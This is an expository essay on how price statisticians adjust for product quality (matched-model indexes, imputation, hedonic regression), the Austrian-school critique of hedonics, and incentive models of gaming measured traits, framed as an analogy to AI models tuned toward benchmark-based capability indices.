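# Quality adjustment in inflation statistics and the tailoring of AI models to capability indices

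## How do statisticians separate a higher price from a better product?

A price index, such as the consumer price index that governments publish as a measure of inflation, tracks how the price of a set of products changes over time. Compiling one is harder because manufacturers keep changing what they sell. When a new washing machine costs more than the model it replaces, some of the increase may be inflation and some may pay for a better machine. Quality adjustment removes the part of a price change that is due to a better or worse product. Statisticians often do this by listing a product's features and putting a price on each.

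Economists of the Austrian school object that this correction can hide inflation. A related worry is that sellers could improve the features an official number depends on and neglect the rest. The same could happen with AI models, which buyers compare by their scores on standard tests. Price statistics are older, and statistical agencies document their methods in detail, so the mechanics are easiest to see there.

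### Comparing each product with itself

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the consumer price index, which is used in setting tax brackets, benefit thresholds and wage agreements. *Consumer Price Index*, a chapter of the Bureau's methods handbook, describes a procedure that starts with price collectors returning to the same shop, finding the item they priced last time and recording its price again. The Bureau divides the new price by the old one and averages these ratios within each category, giving more weight to items on which people spend more.

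A matched-model index is a price index that compares each product only with itself from one period to the next. If bread takes 60% of spending and its price rises by 5%, while milk takes 40% and doesn't change in price, the index rises by 3%. Statisticians don't have to decide how much better one loaf is than another, because the index never compares different loaves.

That works until the item is no longer sold. *At What Price?* (2002), the National Academies' expert review of American price statistics, reports an estimate that about 4% of price quotations each month in 1995 involved a replacement item. Over a year, that came to roughly 30% of the items due to stay in the sample. Turnover is much faster in electronics. When the economist Ariel Pakes studied personal computers in the late 1990s, only 8 to 23% of the machines on sale in one year were still on sale the next.

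Dropping vanished items and averaging the price changes of the rest can miss the steepest price falls, as Pakes (2003) showed for computers in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*. Computers are withdrawn from sale mostly because something better has made them obsolete, so the ones that disappear are the ones whose market value has dropped most. For 1995 to 1999, his matched-model indexes, which leave out the missing machines, barely moved, while an index that estimated prices for those machines fell by 15 to 19% a year.

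Statisticians can also make the opposite error and miss a genuine rise in price. Matsumoto and Stockburger (2025) point out in *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* that manufacturers often save a price increase for the launch of a new model. A statistician who treats that model as an unrelated product will miss the increase. Ignoring quality is therefore not a safe default, because every way of handling a replacement involves some judgement about quality.

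### Filling in the missing price

A shop might replace a laptop that sold for 1,000 dollars last month with a 1,100-dollar version that is the same except for extra memory. To compare like with like, the statistician needs the price of the same laptop in both months, but has only last month's price for the old one and this month's price for the new one. The main remedies estimate either what the old laptop would cost this month or what the new one would have cost last month.

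Direct comparison is the simplest method. If an analyst judges the two versions essentially the same, the whole difference counts as a change in price, and the laptop goes into the index with a 10% rise. This is sensible when only the packaging has changed, but it overstates inflation when the new laptop has more memory.

An analyst who thinks the versions differ, but cannot say by how much, can fall back on imputation, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the old item's price would have moved in line with the prices of similar items. For food and services, the Bureau usually uses all similar items in the same area. For vehicles, clothing and other durable goods, whose prices tend to jump when new models arrive, it often uses only items that are being replaced at the same time and whose quality change analysts have already valued or judged to be nil. Suppose the prices of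 similar laptops fell by 1%. The Bureau would assume that the old laptop would now cost 990 dollars, record a 1% fall in the index, and treat the other 110 dollars of the new laptop's 1,100-dollar price as better quality, without anyone having valued the memory. Statisticians call this an implicit quality adjustment, and it can be large.

The alternative is to value the difference explicitly. Sometimes this takes only arithmetic, as with package sizes. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter of guidance for statistical offices, gives an example in which two units of a replacement do the job of three units of the original. If the replacement sells for twice the price per unit, the true price increase is 33%, not 100%.

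When a product gains a new feature, statisticians can estimate the feature's value from producers' cost data. They take the cost of making the feature and add a markup. If this values the extra memory at 60 dollars, the new laptop would have cost 1,060 dollars last month, and the recorded price rise is from 1,060 to 1,100 dollars, or 3.8%. The weakness of this method is that a feature's cost may be well above or below its value to the buyer.

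The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses cost data to adjust the prices of computers, including laptops. According to its computer factsheet, *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, the agency has made these adjustments since 2003 with a database of component costs that covers the processor, memory, storage, video card and monitor size. Price collectors also switch to a newer machine of the same grade before the old one sells out, because otherwise the sample would soon consist of the worst computers in the shop.

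### The hedonic regression

The remaining remedy, hedonic regression, uses market prices to value a change in quality. It is a statistical fit of price on product characteristics. The statistician collects prices and specifications for many laptops and estimates how much more a laptop costs, on average, for each extra gigabyte of memory when the other recorded specifications are the same. A recorded specification, such as memory size, is called a measured characteristic.

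In a common version, the time-dummy regression, the statistician pools the prices from two neighbouring periods and fits one equation to all of them:

log price = constant + (value per unit × characteristic) + period effect

The constant is the baseline log price of a laptop in the first period, before the equation counts any characteristics. The characteristic is an amount, such as the number of gigabytes, and its value per unit is the coefficient that the regression estimates. A real equation has a term that multiplies amount by value per unit for each characteristic, plus an error term for whatever the characteristics do not explain. The period effect is zero in the first period. In the second, it is the quality-adjusted price change, or how much more or less expensive laptops have become after accounting for their characteristics. Because the equation uses logarithms, the coefficients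 represent proportional changes in price rather than dollar amounts.

If the laptop gained 16 gigabytes of memory and the regression gives a coefficient of 0.00481 per gigabyte, the extra memory adds 0.077 to the log price, or 8% to the price. The old laptop with the new memory would therefore have cost about 1,080 dollars last month. The recorded price rise is from 1,080 to 1,100 dollars, about 1.9% rather than the unadjusted 10%. The period effect gives the same answer if every laptop on the market changed in this way. The log price rose by 0.0953, memory accounts for 0.0770 of that, and the remaining 0.0183 corresponds to a rise of about 1.9%.

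The size of the adjustment depends on the regression's coefficient. If the regression had valued the memory at 15%, the same two prices would have produced a fall of 4.3%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* describes a 42-inch plasma television at 1,250 dollars replacing a 27-inch tube set at 250 dollars. The Bureau's regression implies that a set with the new features would have cost 1,345 dollars in the previous period, so the index records a 7.1% fall even though the new set's price is five times the old one's. Matsumoto and Stockburger warn that a bad regression can be worse than no adjustment at all.

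They also call it a major misconception that hedonic methods always lower inflation. For the laptop, the hedonic regression gave higher inflation than imputation did. Imputation recorded a 1% fall because it treated the whole launch increase as quality. The regression attributed only part of the increase to the memory and counted the rest as inflation.

### What the coefficients mean

The theory behind the method supports a more modest reading of the 8% than the satisfaction that buyers get from the memory. The Bureau of Labor Statistics encourages the satisfaction reading when it describes the regression as estimating the "value of the utility" from each characteristic, because economists use "utility" to mean satisfaction.

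Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, treated a product as a bundle of characteristics. Each buyer has a schedule of what they would pay for more of a characteristic, and each seller has a schedule of what they would accept for supplying it. A sale happens where a buyer's schedule just touches a seller's. The prices a statistician observes are these meeting points, across buyers with different tastes and incomes and sellers with different costs. These prices would trace out sellers' costs if all sellers were identical, and buyers' willingness to pay if all buyers were identical. In real markets both buyers and sellers vary, so hedonic prices, in Rosen's words, "reveal little about underlying supply and demand functions".

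For the laptop, the 8% reflects the market price of memory. The statistician applies the same 80-dollar correction whether the buyer is a video editor who would have paid 400 dollars for the memory or a pensioner who will never use it, because both face the same price.

Rosen assumed perfect competition. Pakes allowed sellers some power over their prices, which is more realistic for new technology but makes the coefficients even harder to interpret. In his account, the hedonic function is the expected cost of making a product with given characteristics plus the expected markup, which depends on what rivals are selling. When a faster chip arrives, computers with the previous fastest chip lose their premium, and the coefficient on speed changes even though buyers' preference for speed has not. In his data, the coefficients changed sharply from year to year, and some changed sign.

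Pakes argued that the method works despite this. If someone who bought a computer last year receives enough extra money to buy the same bundle of characteristics at this year's prices, they can repeat last year's purchase or choose something better, so the compensation is at least sufficient. The regression only has to predict what the bundle would cost now, which doesn't require measuring satisfaction. Pakes's price predictions were steady even though his coefficients were not. The computer index hardly moved when he changed the list of characteristics and the form of the equation. His argument assumes that the old bundle, or something close to it, is still available and that the listed characteristics are all the buyer cares about. The second assumption is much stronger once sellers have a reason to study the list.

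### Which American prices get a hedonic adjustment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' current item-by-item list, last modified in August 2025, includes fewer items with hedonic adjustments than one might expect from the controversy over the method.

| Method | Items in the US consumer price index |
|---|---|
| Hedonic regression | Most adults' and children's clothing and footwear; watches; refrigerators, washers, dryers, cookers and microwave ovens; televisions, other video equipment and cameras; phones and smartwatches; landline, wireless, internet and cable or satellite television service |
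| Cost data | Computers and peripherals; new, used and leased cars and trucks |
| Special housing adjustments, partly hedonic | Rent, and the estimated rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes: mainly the age of the building, also parking and air conditioning |
| None listed | Food and drink, including restaurant meals; motor fuel, electricity and gas; medical care and medicines; education and childcare; software; furniture; toys and game consoles; insurance; air fares; most other services |

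"None" in this list means that the Bureau has no standing model or cost data for valuing a change in the product's features. An analyst still has to consider quality when a box of cereal disappears, and must choose between direct comparison, a correction for size and imputation. Medical care is the most striking of several notable omissions. Much of its improvement over the decades has been in patients' outcomes, and good measures of quality are hard to find.

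The products that usually come up in arguments about hedonics have little weight in the index. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, computers and peripherals made up 0.293% of it in December 2025, and all information technology, including phones and internet service, made up 1.714%. The agency estimates that its quality adjustments outside housing change measured inflation by only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year.

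### What happens when the methods run on millions of sales

Hedonics plays a small role in the official index partly because somebody has to record the characteristics, fit the regressions and review each replacement. In *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, which the American Economic Review (2026) published in June, Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) examined what would happen if statisticians worked from shops' own sales records instead. Their first dataset covered memory cards, headphones, coffee makers, boys' jeans and work footwear from 2014 to 2018, with detailed characteristics for each product. They also used the food products from a second dataset, which covered more than 40,000 American stores between 2006 and 2015. Its product descriptions were short, abbreviated text, so they trained neural networks to predict prices from that text.

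They compared a hedonic index with the Laspeyres index, the traditional matched-model formula, which weights each price change by the previous period's spending. The hedonic index estimates price changes for products entering and leaving the market, and it averages the spending shares of both periods to allow for shoppers who switch to cheaper goods. In the consumer goods they studied, the hedonic index showed inflation between 0.9 and 6.2 percentage points a year lower than the Laspeyres index did. For food, a Laspeyres index built from the store data closely followed the official food index, so the gap there comes from the method and not from different prices.

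Some of that gap reflects the switching rather than quality. When Ehrlich and colleagues held the treatment of switching fixed and changed only the treatment of new and vanished products, the average difference was 3.2 points a year for memory cards, 2.6 for headphones, 1.5 for boys' jeans, 0.7 for coffee makers and 0.4 for work footwear. Memory cards and headphones show the largest differences, as one would expect where technology changes quickly. Technical progress does not explain why jeans come third, and the jeans figure is less reliable than the others because jeans were the only group whose hedonic index showed substantial chain drift, an error that can build up when statisticians string many short-period changes together. The data cover only these five narrow product groups and groceries, leaving out much of the economy, including rent and medical care.

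The time-dummy equation holds the value of each characteristic fixed across the two periods and leaves out anything not on the list. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer a different regression, following a method by Erickson and Pakes. They first fit prices to the listed characteristics, then use the errors from that fit, along with the characteristics, to predict how prices change. A pair of headphones that sells for more than its specifications predict, for example, probably has some quality that buyers notice and the list omits. To test the method, they deleted memory size, about the most important characteristic of a memory card, from the regression for memory cards. The index scarcely changed, whereas the same kind of deletion made a much bigger difference in the ordinary regression on price levels. A statistician can therefore recover something about an unmeasured characteristic, provided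 that buyers can see it and pay for it.

Ehrlich and colleagues also tried indexes that need no list of characteristics and instead infer quality from demand. The reasoning is that if a new product wins a large share of sales at a given price, shoppers must think it good. The most general of these indexes ran 3.2 to 12.4 points a year below the Laspeyres index. Its results varied widely with the rule for deciding which products count as established, and under the simplest rule they were often implausibly low. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend the hedonic indexes mainly because they were much less sensitive to small changes in method.

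For AI models, test results take the place of memory size and screen width. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI models. A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

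## What did Austrian-school critics object to, and whom did they accuse?

The Austrian school is a tradition in economics that began in Vienna in the 1870s and treats value as a matter of individual judgement. Its followers distrust price indices, and many use "inflation" to mean growth in the money supply rather than rising prices. One of them, the economist Antony Mueller, attacked hedonic adjustment in *The Hedonics Hoax* (2005). It appeared in The Free Market, a newsletter of the Mises Institute, an American organisation that promotes the school's ideas.

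Mueller made three claims, each of which could be true without the others. He argued that nobody can measure quality, because its value depends on the person and the situation, and that government officials therefore have to decide which features count as improvements. He also argued that these officials are tempted to look mainly for improvements, because they know governments want low inflation figures.

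### Measuring satisfaction

The argument that nobody can measure quality comes from the economist Ludwig von Mises, the institute's namesake. Measurement needs a constant unit, as when a carpenter measures a table with a ruler that keeps its length. To measure how much satisfaction a dollar buys, an economist would need a person whose tastes never changed and who could report the satisfaction each dollar brought. Real people change their minds all the time, so Mises concluded in *Human Action* (1949) that every method of measuring purchasing power rests on "the illusory image of an eternal and immutable being". In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, his follower Murray Rothbard blamed this mistake on a careless analogy with weight and length.

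Changing tastes do cause trouble in practice. *Evolving Market Baskets*, the chapter on quality in the National Academies' *At What Price?*, gives the example of shirts. When manufacturers moved from cotton to synthetic fabric, people regarded the change as an improvement, and they regarded the later move back to cotton as an improvement too.

Defenders of hedonic regression usually reply that it isn't meant to measure satisfaction. Zvi Griliches, who helped pioneer its use in price indices, described it as a tool for estimating missing prices and wrote that "its goals were modest". He left open whether the resulting index had any clear meaning for people's welfare. Pakes defended the method on similar grounds, since predicting a price doesn't require measuring satisfaction.

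This reply defends the calculation, but not everything statisticians say about it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Common Misconceptions about the Consumer Price Index* describes the agency's objective as the change in what consumers must spend "to maintain a constant level of satisfaction", which is very close to what Mises thought impossible. The National Academies panel raised a milder version of this problem. Adjusting for better mobile phones makes the index more accurate for people who use them, but can make it less accurate for people who don't.

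Mises's argument is also a problem for the critics, because if there is no true measure of quality, they cannot show that the official inflation rate is below the true one. They can say only that the adjusted figure is lower than the unadjusted one. Mises Daily's *The Many Failures of the CPI* comes close to conceding this when it discusses John Williams, whose website ShadowStats publishes much higher inflation figures based on older official methods. According to the article, it is "hard to say" whether his figures are more accurate, because they have the same flawed foundations as the government's.

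### Choosing what counts as an improvement

Mueller's more concrete complaint was that an official at the Bureau of Labor Statistics has to decide whether a new feature is a change in quality at all before anyone can run a regression. He exaggerated the official's power in one respect, because the regression estimates the value of a feature from market prices. But officials choose which features go into the regression, and they can remove one if they don't believe the result.

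*Evolving Market Baskets* gives examples of this. Researchers building a model of television prices dropped stereo sound because the regression implied that it made a set cheaper. In an early model of computer prices, the estimated value of video memory was implausibly high, so the researchers left it out and added it later, when the estimates had stabilized. Bureau staff judged their model of video recorder prices satisfactory mainly because the estimates matched what they had expected. These decisions may all have been sensible, but they mean that the statistician's expectations influence a result that looks purely statistical. The panel accepted that "lots of ad hoc judgments are inevitable".

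Analysts also must decide whether a replacement differs enough from the old product to need an adjustment. Brown and Stockburger (2006), in *Item replacement and quality change in apparel price indexes*, counted these decisions for American clothing prices over three years. Of 34,788 replacements, analysts treated 45% as comparable with the old item and adjusted 28% with a hedonic regression. They judged the remaining 27% too different to compare and imputed the price changes.

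Decisions about comparability can depend on the tools analysts have. In a Bureau study of microwave ovens, analysts using the standard procedure judged that 5 of 39 replacements were not comparable with the old model. When they had a regression to consult, the number rose to 21. For video recorders, the number fell from 63 of 130 to 47. These shifts concerned the National Academies panel because they change how much of a price difference enters the index.

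Austria's statistical office makes the judgement unusually visible. When its staff cannot put an exact value on the difference between two products, they choose whether to attribute none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the price difference to quality. They choose 25% for differences that are "small but relevant" and 75% for significant differences in important features.

In January 2026 the Austrian central bank published *HICP* (Conflitti, Goldhammer and colleagues, 2026), a study named after the European Union's harmonised consumer price index. It examined how far such choices could move inflation, but had to work without a standard for correct quality adjustment, because nobody has one. It cites the German statistician Neubauer, who concluded in 1999, in a narrower form of Mises's objection, that without such a standard nobody can say how large the error is.

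They therefore calculated two extremes. At one extreme, the whole price difference between an old product and its replacement counts as inflation. At the other, the whole difference counts as quality, so the replacement adds nothing to inflation. An official index that lies well outside this range for years would be suspect. They ran the test on 12 products in Austria and 10 in Italy. These are some of the Austrian results, as average inflation in per cent a year from 2011 to 2017:

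| Product | Whole difference counted as inflation | Official adjustment | Whole difference counted as quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops and tablets | −0.1 | −3.1 | −5.3 |
| Laundry detergent | −1.2 | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| Sinks | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Bedroom furniture | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Washing machines | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Simple average of all 12 products | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

The official figure fell inside the range for 10 of the 12 Austrian products. For the other two, electric razors and men's jeans, it was slightly above the range, which would overstate inflation rather than hide it. In Italy, the official figure fell outside the range for four of the ten products, two above and two below, and never by more than 0.03 percentage points. Most of the Italian indices were close to the lower limit, which could mean that the statistical office adjusts some products too much. But the office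 defines products so narrowly that the two limits were never more than half a point apart.

Conflitti and colleagues found no systematic bias in either country. Their test would catch gross abuse, but they acknowledge that an office could stay within the limits while repeatedly choosing defensible methods that push inflation one way. Austrian laptop inflation could have come out anywhere in a range of more than five points and still passed. The products they tested also make up only about 3% of the Austrian index and 2% of the Italian one. Mueller was right that officials have discretion and that it can matter a good deal for a single product, but that doesn't show they have used it to lower inflation.

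### The government's interest in a low figure

Mueller wrote that statisticians face an "implicit pressure" because governments and central banks like to hear that inflation is low. *How CPI calculations misrepresent real inflation*, published by ECAEF, a foundation that promotes Austrian economics, describes the financial motive. When official inflation is low, governments spend less on cost-of-living increases for benefits and state pensions. Interest rates also tend to be lower, so governments pay less on their debt. In the United States, Social Security payments, federal pensions, tax thresholds and the returns on inflation-protected government bonds all follow the consumer price index.

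The alleged budgetary motive was real. In January 1995 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Senate Finance Committee that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about one percentage point a year. After hearings, the committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin and including Robert Gordon, to investigate. According to Gordon (2006), in *The Boskin Commission Report*, some members of Congress were at first sympathetic to cutting the budget deficit by raising benefits and tax thresholds by less than measured inflation, but the retirees' organisation AARP sent lobbyists to talk them out of it. Berndt (2006), in *The Boskin Commission Report After a Decade*, also links interest in price measurement at the time to the struggle over deficits.

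Small differences in a price index can add up to large sums for a government. Cashell (2008), in *The Chained Consumer Price Index*, reports an estimate that the federal debt would have been about 200 billion dollars lower if the government had used the chained index for ten years. That index typically rises about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the main one. The difference comes from allowing for shoppers who switch to cheaper kinds of goods, and is unrelated to quality adjustment.

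The Boskin Commission reported in 1996 that the index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed about 0.6 points of this to new products and to improvements in quality that the index had missed. If that is right, the statisticians were adjusting too little for quality. Gordon later argued that the commission should have put the total at 1.2 or 1.3 points.

The commission's finding is weaker evidence against Mueller than it looks. The commission estimated the quality bias in each of 27 categories of spending, but it had no empirical evidence for 9 of them. For those 9, according to *Evolving Market Baskets*, it relied on description and guesswork. A suspicious critic could also point out that the politicians who appointed the commission stood to save money if it found that inflation was overstated.

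The results of the Bureau's wider use of hedonic regression are a better test. Mueller was right about the timing. John Greenlees, who ran the consumer price index programme during the Boskin inquiry, writes in *The BLS Response to the Boskin Commission Report* (2006) that the commission did not recommend more hedonic modelling but may have been "a major stimulus" to it. From 1998 the Bureau introduced hedonic models for computers, televisions and several household appliances.

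If hedonic adjustment was meant to lower measured inflation, it failed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites an estimate by its own economists that the hedonic models in use outside housing and clothing had raised overall inflation by about 0.005 percentage points a year. The newer models covered only about 1% of the index by weight, and they often replaced larger quality adjustments made by other methods. In the second half of 1999, for example, the published index for video equipment other than televisions fell at an annual rate of 13.2%. It would have fallen at 11.5% with hedonic adjustment of video recorders.

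Computers were the main exception. In 1998 hedonic adjustment made the computer index 6.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Since computers made up only 0.234% of the consumer price index, this took less than 0.02 percentage points off overall inflation. The computer adjustments may also have been too large. Without drawing on Austrian theory, Feenstra and Knittel suggest in *Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* that conventional hedonic methods can exaggerate the fall in computer prices, because changes in software affect how well a computer works.

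Housing and clothing have more weight in the index. Adjusting for the ageing of buildings regularly raises measured housing inflation, because a tenant who pays the same rent for an older flat is getting slightly less. Brown and Stockburger found that hedonic adjustment lowered clothing inflation by 0.2 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2005, although it raised the figure for men's clothing. An earlier study, of late 1991, found that it raised clothing inflation overall.

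Most of these estimates come from the agency the critics accuse. The National Academies panel, which was independent of the Bureau, also concluded that hedonic adjustment had little effect on the index outside computers. It still recommended caution about using the method more widely, because it doubted the credibility of the models. It defended hedonics by saying "there is nothing better" for some kinds of quality change.

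The estimates compare hedonic regression with the Bureau's other ways of adjusting for quality, not with making no adjustment, so they leave out the effect of quality adjustment as a whole. The Bureau makes most quality adjustments implicitly, through imputation. Greenlees describes research on 1984 data which found that the Bureau's quality adjustments as a whole had lowered measured inflation significantly. The critics concentrated on hedonics, an exotic-sounding part of the system that has a small effect.

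Even so, the largest claims about official methods don't hold up. Some critics believe that changes in these methods since the late 1970s have lowered reported American inflation by about seven percentage points a year. They attribute three points to the geometric mean, a way of averaging prices that allows for shoppers switching between similar products, and four to hedonics and the use of rents to measure homeowners' costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that the geometric mean accounts for less than 0.3 points.

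The Bureau also didn't act like an agency looking for reasons to report low inflation. It disputed the Boskin Commission's estimates of quality bias. It published a separate series for the slower-rising index that Cashell describes, so benefits and tax thresholds would follow that index only if Congress changed the law. The Bureau did adopt the geometric mean in 1999, as the commission had recommended, which lowered the inflation figure used for benefits. Governments had a reason to want a low number, but the evidence doesn't show that statisticians used quality adjustment to produce one.

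### What the critics said about sellers

All of these accusations are against governments, central banks and statisticians. Mueller barely mentions sellers. He wrote that a company with a new product "will be happy to say that there is an improvement", and that its technicians will gladly calculate how large it is. He argued that an engineer's idea of an improvement may be worth nothing to buyers.

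Some evidence suggests that companies exaggerated quality improvements when reporting to the statisticians. Carmakers supplied the Bureau with the cost data behind its quality adjustments for new models. Jack Triplett, an economist who had worked at the Bureau, recalled that the carmakers "tried to attribute too much price change to quality improvements". He was describing how they reported costs, not how they designed cars.

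*Why Official Inflation Measures Don't Work*, a later article in the Mises Institute's Mises Wire, comes closer to an argument about sellers. It argues that producers advertise improvements buyers can measure, such as a car's horsepower or a computer's processor speed, but keep quiet about a cheaper casing or inferior wiring. Statisticians therefore adjust for the improvements and miss the deterioration, so the official inflation rate is too low.

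The Bureau of Labor Statistics replies to critics that it adjusts for losses of quality as well as gains. But it can adjust only for losses that analysts notice, so this doesn't answer the argument about hidden wiring. The National Academies panel had a similar concern, and advised the Bureau to study quality change in randomly selected products as well as those where staff already expected to find it, so that errors in both directions would be more likely to be found. But the Mises Wire article doesn't establish that the overall error is downward, because statisticians can also miss improvements that aren't visible when a product is sold, such as a car's greater resistance to rust.

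American trade unions had complained about deteriorating products much earlier. Reinsdorf and Triplett (2009), in *A Review of Reviews*, describe a dispute during the Second World War, when the government tied permitted wage increases to the official index. Two union leaders, George Meany and R. J. Thomas, claimed that the cost of living had risen by 43.5% between January 1941 and December 1943, compared with the official figure of 23.4%. One of their explanations was that manufacturers were relabelling lower-grade goods as higher-grade ones and the index did not account for the decline in quality. A committee of economists led by Wesley Mitchell largely sided with the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

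Both the unions and the Austrian critics complained that sellers deceive their customers and that the index does not capture the deception. Neither claimed that sellers changed their products to influence the index. That claim is a later inference, and it requires a motive that these critics never supplied. A government can save billions when measured inflation is lower, but a television manufacturer has no obvious reason to care how its new model affects the consumer price index.

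## When does a seller gain by improving only what is measured?

A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results has a much clearer reason to care about a measure. In the American debate over such pay around 1990, supporters expected it to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this dispute in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) to introduce a model of jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure.

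### Two tasks and one bonus

In the model, an employer pays a worker a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task. People will do some work without a bonus, so a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches both the tested skills and the untested ones. With a bonus for the tested skills, the teacher puts more effort into them. If that leaves less time and energy for the untested skills, the teacher puts less effort into those.

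The best bonus for one task therefore depends on what happens to the other. In the simplest case, the employer measures one task perfectly and can't measure the other at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then reduces to:

bonus = value of measured task − (value of unmeasured task × displacement)

The values are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer. Displacement is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. Suppose a school values an extra hour on tested skills at 10 dollars and an extra hour on untested skills at 8, and each extra tested hour displaces half an untested one. The best bonus is then 10 − (0.5 × 8) = 6 dollars an hour. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is lower still.

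The best reward for a measured task can be zero even when the task is valuable. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but not how much care the builder took. If careless work is worthless and the builder can switch effort freely between speed and care, any reward for speed draws all the effort away from care, so the homeowner does best to offer a fixed price. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this explained why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive. Rewards for punctuality are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

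The argument requires effort to be limited, so that more work on one task makes work on the other harder. It also requires the neglected task to be hard to observe, because otherwise the employer could reward it too. The result reverses when the tasks help each other. If preparing pupils for the test makes it easier to teach them to reason, displacement is negative. In the school example, if each hour of tested teaching adds half an hour of untested teaching, the best bonus rises from 6 to 14 dollars and both kinds of teaching increase.

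Customers, rather than an employer, reward a manufacturer. They pay for features that they can see or that someone they trust has measured. Engineers who work on one feature have less time for others, so a manufacturer can face the same choice as the teacher.

### A product with one hidden feature

A hypothetical product has a measured characteristic x and an unmeasured characteristic u. One unit of either adds 0.05 to the log of the product's value, which raises the value by about 5%. The seller raises x by 2 and cuts u by 2. The changes cancel, so the new version is exactly as good as the old one, which sold for 100 dollars.

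The statistician uses a regression that includes only x and values the improvement at 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 in log price, or 10.5%. The new version's estimated price in the previous period is therefore 110.5 dollars.

If buyers notice the loss of u, they won't pay more, so the price stays at 100. The index compares 100 with 110.5 and reads 90.5, a fall of 9.5%, although people are paying the same price for the same quality. If buyers don't notice, the price rises to 110.5. The index then reads 100, showing no inflation, although people are paying 10.5% more for the same quality.

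| | Buyers notice the loss of u | Buyers do not notice |
|---|---|---|
| New price | 100 | 110.5 |
| Correct index | 100 | 110.5 |
| Index based on x alone | 90.5 | 100 |

The index is 9.5% too low in both cases. The error comes from leaving out the loss of u, and its size doesn't depend on the price buyers pay, so it remains even when alert buyers avoid overpaying. Direct comparison, which makes no quality adjustment, would have given the right answer both times, but only because the changes in x and u cancel. If the seller had improved x and left u unchanged, direct comparison would have been wrong and the regression right.

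The seller's profit depends on whether buyers notice. If they do, the seller still gets 100 dollars and gains only if cutting u saves more than improving x costs. If they don't, the seller collects an extra 10.5 dollars for a product that is no better. An index can therefore be wrong even when no seller profits from the error.

### When the measured feature stands in for the hidden one

The example assumes that the regression finds the true value of x. It often won't, as Erickson and Pakes (2011) explain in *An Experimental Component Index for the CPI*. If products with more x also tend to have more u, the coefficient on x includes part of the value of u.

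Suppose each extra unit of x usually comes with an extra unit of u in the products on sale. The regression estimate of x's value is then 0.10 instead of 0.05. When one seller raises x by 2 and cuts u by 2, the statistician estimates that the new version would have cost 122.1 dollars. If buyers notice the cut and the price stays at 100 dollars, the index is 81.9, and the error is about twice as large as before.

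Buyers who notice tailoring can eventually correct the index, provided that tailoring is common enough to affect the pattern of prices and the statistician fits the regression again. If every seller gives up one unit of u for each extra unit of x, and buyers notice, products with more x will sell for no more than the others. A new regression will then give x a value of zero, and the index will correctly read 100. If buyers don't notice, prices won't reflect u and the error will remain.

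Erickson and Pakes used American television prices from 2000 to early 2003 to study unmeasured quality. Their regressions on ten variables, including screen size and brand, explained 94 to 97% of the variation in log prices. But the characteristics explained only about 2% of the variation in price changes over two months. The data recorded whether a set had a flat screen, for example, but not how sharp the picture was.

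For televisions that were about to disappear from the shops, the part of the price that the listed characteristics didn't explain fell by about 1.6% of the price in two months, compared with 0.3% for all the sets that remained on sale over those two months. Better sets were making the disappearing sets obsolete in ways the list missed. A standard hedonic index fell by about 10% a year, almost the same as a matched-model index, and the indices that Erickson and Pakes corrected for hidden quality fell faster. The unmeasured features of new televisions were improving, so leaving them out made inflation look too high, whereas tailoring would make it look too low.

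### Improvement and gaming

A seller who trades u for x has made a real improvement in x. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the term gaming for obtaining a better measurement without improving anything. Their work is part of strategic classification, a field that studies how people respond when they know the rule that will be used to judge them. Some of these responses are desirable, as when a student studies because there is an exam, but earlier researchers in the field tended to treat them all as undesirable.

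In their main example, a teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. Suppose that an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by counting both marks equally, even though it is not the quickest way to raise either one.

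This stops working when gaming takes little enough effort. If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark, the student can gain the same points in 40 minutes by cheating for 20 and copying for 20. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme based on these marks can then make studying worthwhile, as long as higher marks never lower the grade. They also prove that if any such scheme can encourage the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too, so the simplicity of a weighted sum does not make a measure vulnerable to gaming.

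Their result is encouraging for work that raises several scores at once, but it does not help with a quality that raises none of them. A student who cares only about marks will put no effort into such a quality, however the scores are weighted.

Repeated tests may favour real improvement. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a version of the model in which real improvement carries over to the next round, while gaming has to be redone. The evaluator can then encourage a wider range of good behaviour. Another extension, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), covers people who don't fully know the rule or how their actions affect the result.

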